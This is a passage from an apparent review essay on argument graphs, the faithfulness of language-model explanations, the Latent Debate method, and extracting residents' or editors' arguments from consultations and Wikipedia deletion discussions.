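Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, describing their explanations as entirely internal to the graph. They add a language model as a judge, without giving it the graph or its scores. If the judge's answer differs from the graph's and its confidence is high enough, the program looks for a single link whose removal would make the two answers match. It removes the link if the gain in agreement outweighs the disruption to the graph. This may correct mistakes, but the final graph then partly reflects a judgement that it doesn't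 explain.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test of the explanations that 18 models write in ordinary language. In one example, a model compares two patients' risk of heart disease, then answers again after a detail changes. Another model tries to predict the new answer, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations often made the predictions more accurate, although there was much room for improvement. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had behaved the same way on that question, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that an explanation contains some information specific to the model that wrote it.

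*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers and write explanations the same way they write any other text, so an explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. It also points out that a model's answer and explanation can both change when it receives the same question again. The two views are compatible, because an explanation could help predict a model's behaviour without reporting what happened inside it.

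The same kind of test could show whether an argument graph reflects a model's reasons. Suppose a claim in the graph depends mainly on one argument. Researchers could tell the model that this argument is false, ask about the claim directly, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. If it usually did, the graph would be good evidence about the model as well as about the formula.

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) builds the graph from the model's internal states instead of its words. As a model processes a claim, each layer produces a list of numbers for each word. The researchers estimate whether each of these states leans toward "true" or "false". A connection between two states counts as support if they lean the same way and as an attack if they don't. A gradual semantics then computes a verdict from the graph.

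For three small models, this verdict matched the model's own answer 83.6, 92.4 and 96.6 per cent of the time on average. Averaging the leanings matched the model's answer 80.0, 90.8 and 90.0 per cent of the time, so the graph wasn't needed for much of the agreement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significantly better than those from simpler ways of reading a model's internal states.

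They also call the arguments metaphorical. A node in this graph stands for the state of one layer at one word, and has no content such as "engineers found cracks". The graph may help detect when a model is likely to be wrong, and their detector did about as well as the best existing method they tested. But the graph doesn't provide a reason that a resident or council member could dispute.

### When the arguments belong to other people

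A council deciding on the bridge can ask a language model for the best arguments on each side. If it has held a public consultation, it also has to report what residents argued. A generated list might include excellent points that no resident made and omit one that hundreds raised. A lawyer who wants to know why a court ruled against a client needs the reasons in the judgment, even if a model can generate better ones.

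Tasks like these require argument mining, in the sense of extracting arguments from text, but not necessarily a specialised program for it. A language model with a suitable prompt could extract the arguments, as in Pirozelli and colleagues' system. It would still be subject to the errors in finding links described earlier, so each component should point to the passage it came from. A council officer could then check that a resident made the argument, which is easier than checking that the model has missed nothing.

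Han and colleagues' experiment used material like this. In the 250 discussions they took from Wikipedia, editors discuss whether to keep an article, delete it, merge it with another or redirect its readers elsewhere. A graph is not needed to predict these decisions, since DeepSeek answered 97.4 per cent of the questions about their outcomes correctly without one, compared with 97.8 per cent for the best graph-based version.

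An editor who wrote a deleted article might also want to know which objections decided the matter and whether anyone answered the case for keeping it. To answer these questions, a system has to connect each argument to the editor who made it and to the arguments it replied to. Han and colleagues' graphs keep track of the speakers but let the model add its own reasons, so they would not be a reliable record of the discussion. A reliable record would have to leave out those additions or mark them clearly, as Pirozelli and colleagues do with unstated premises.
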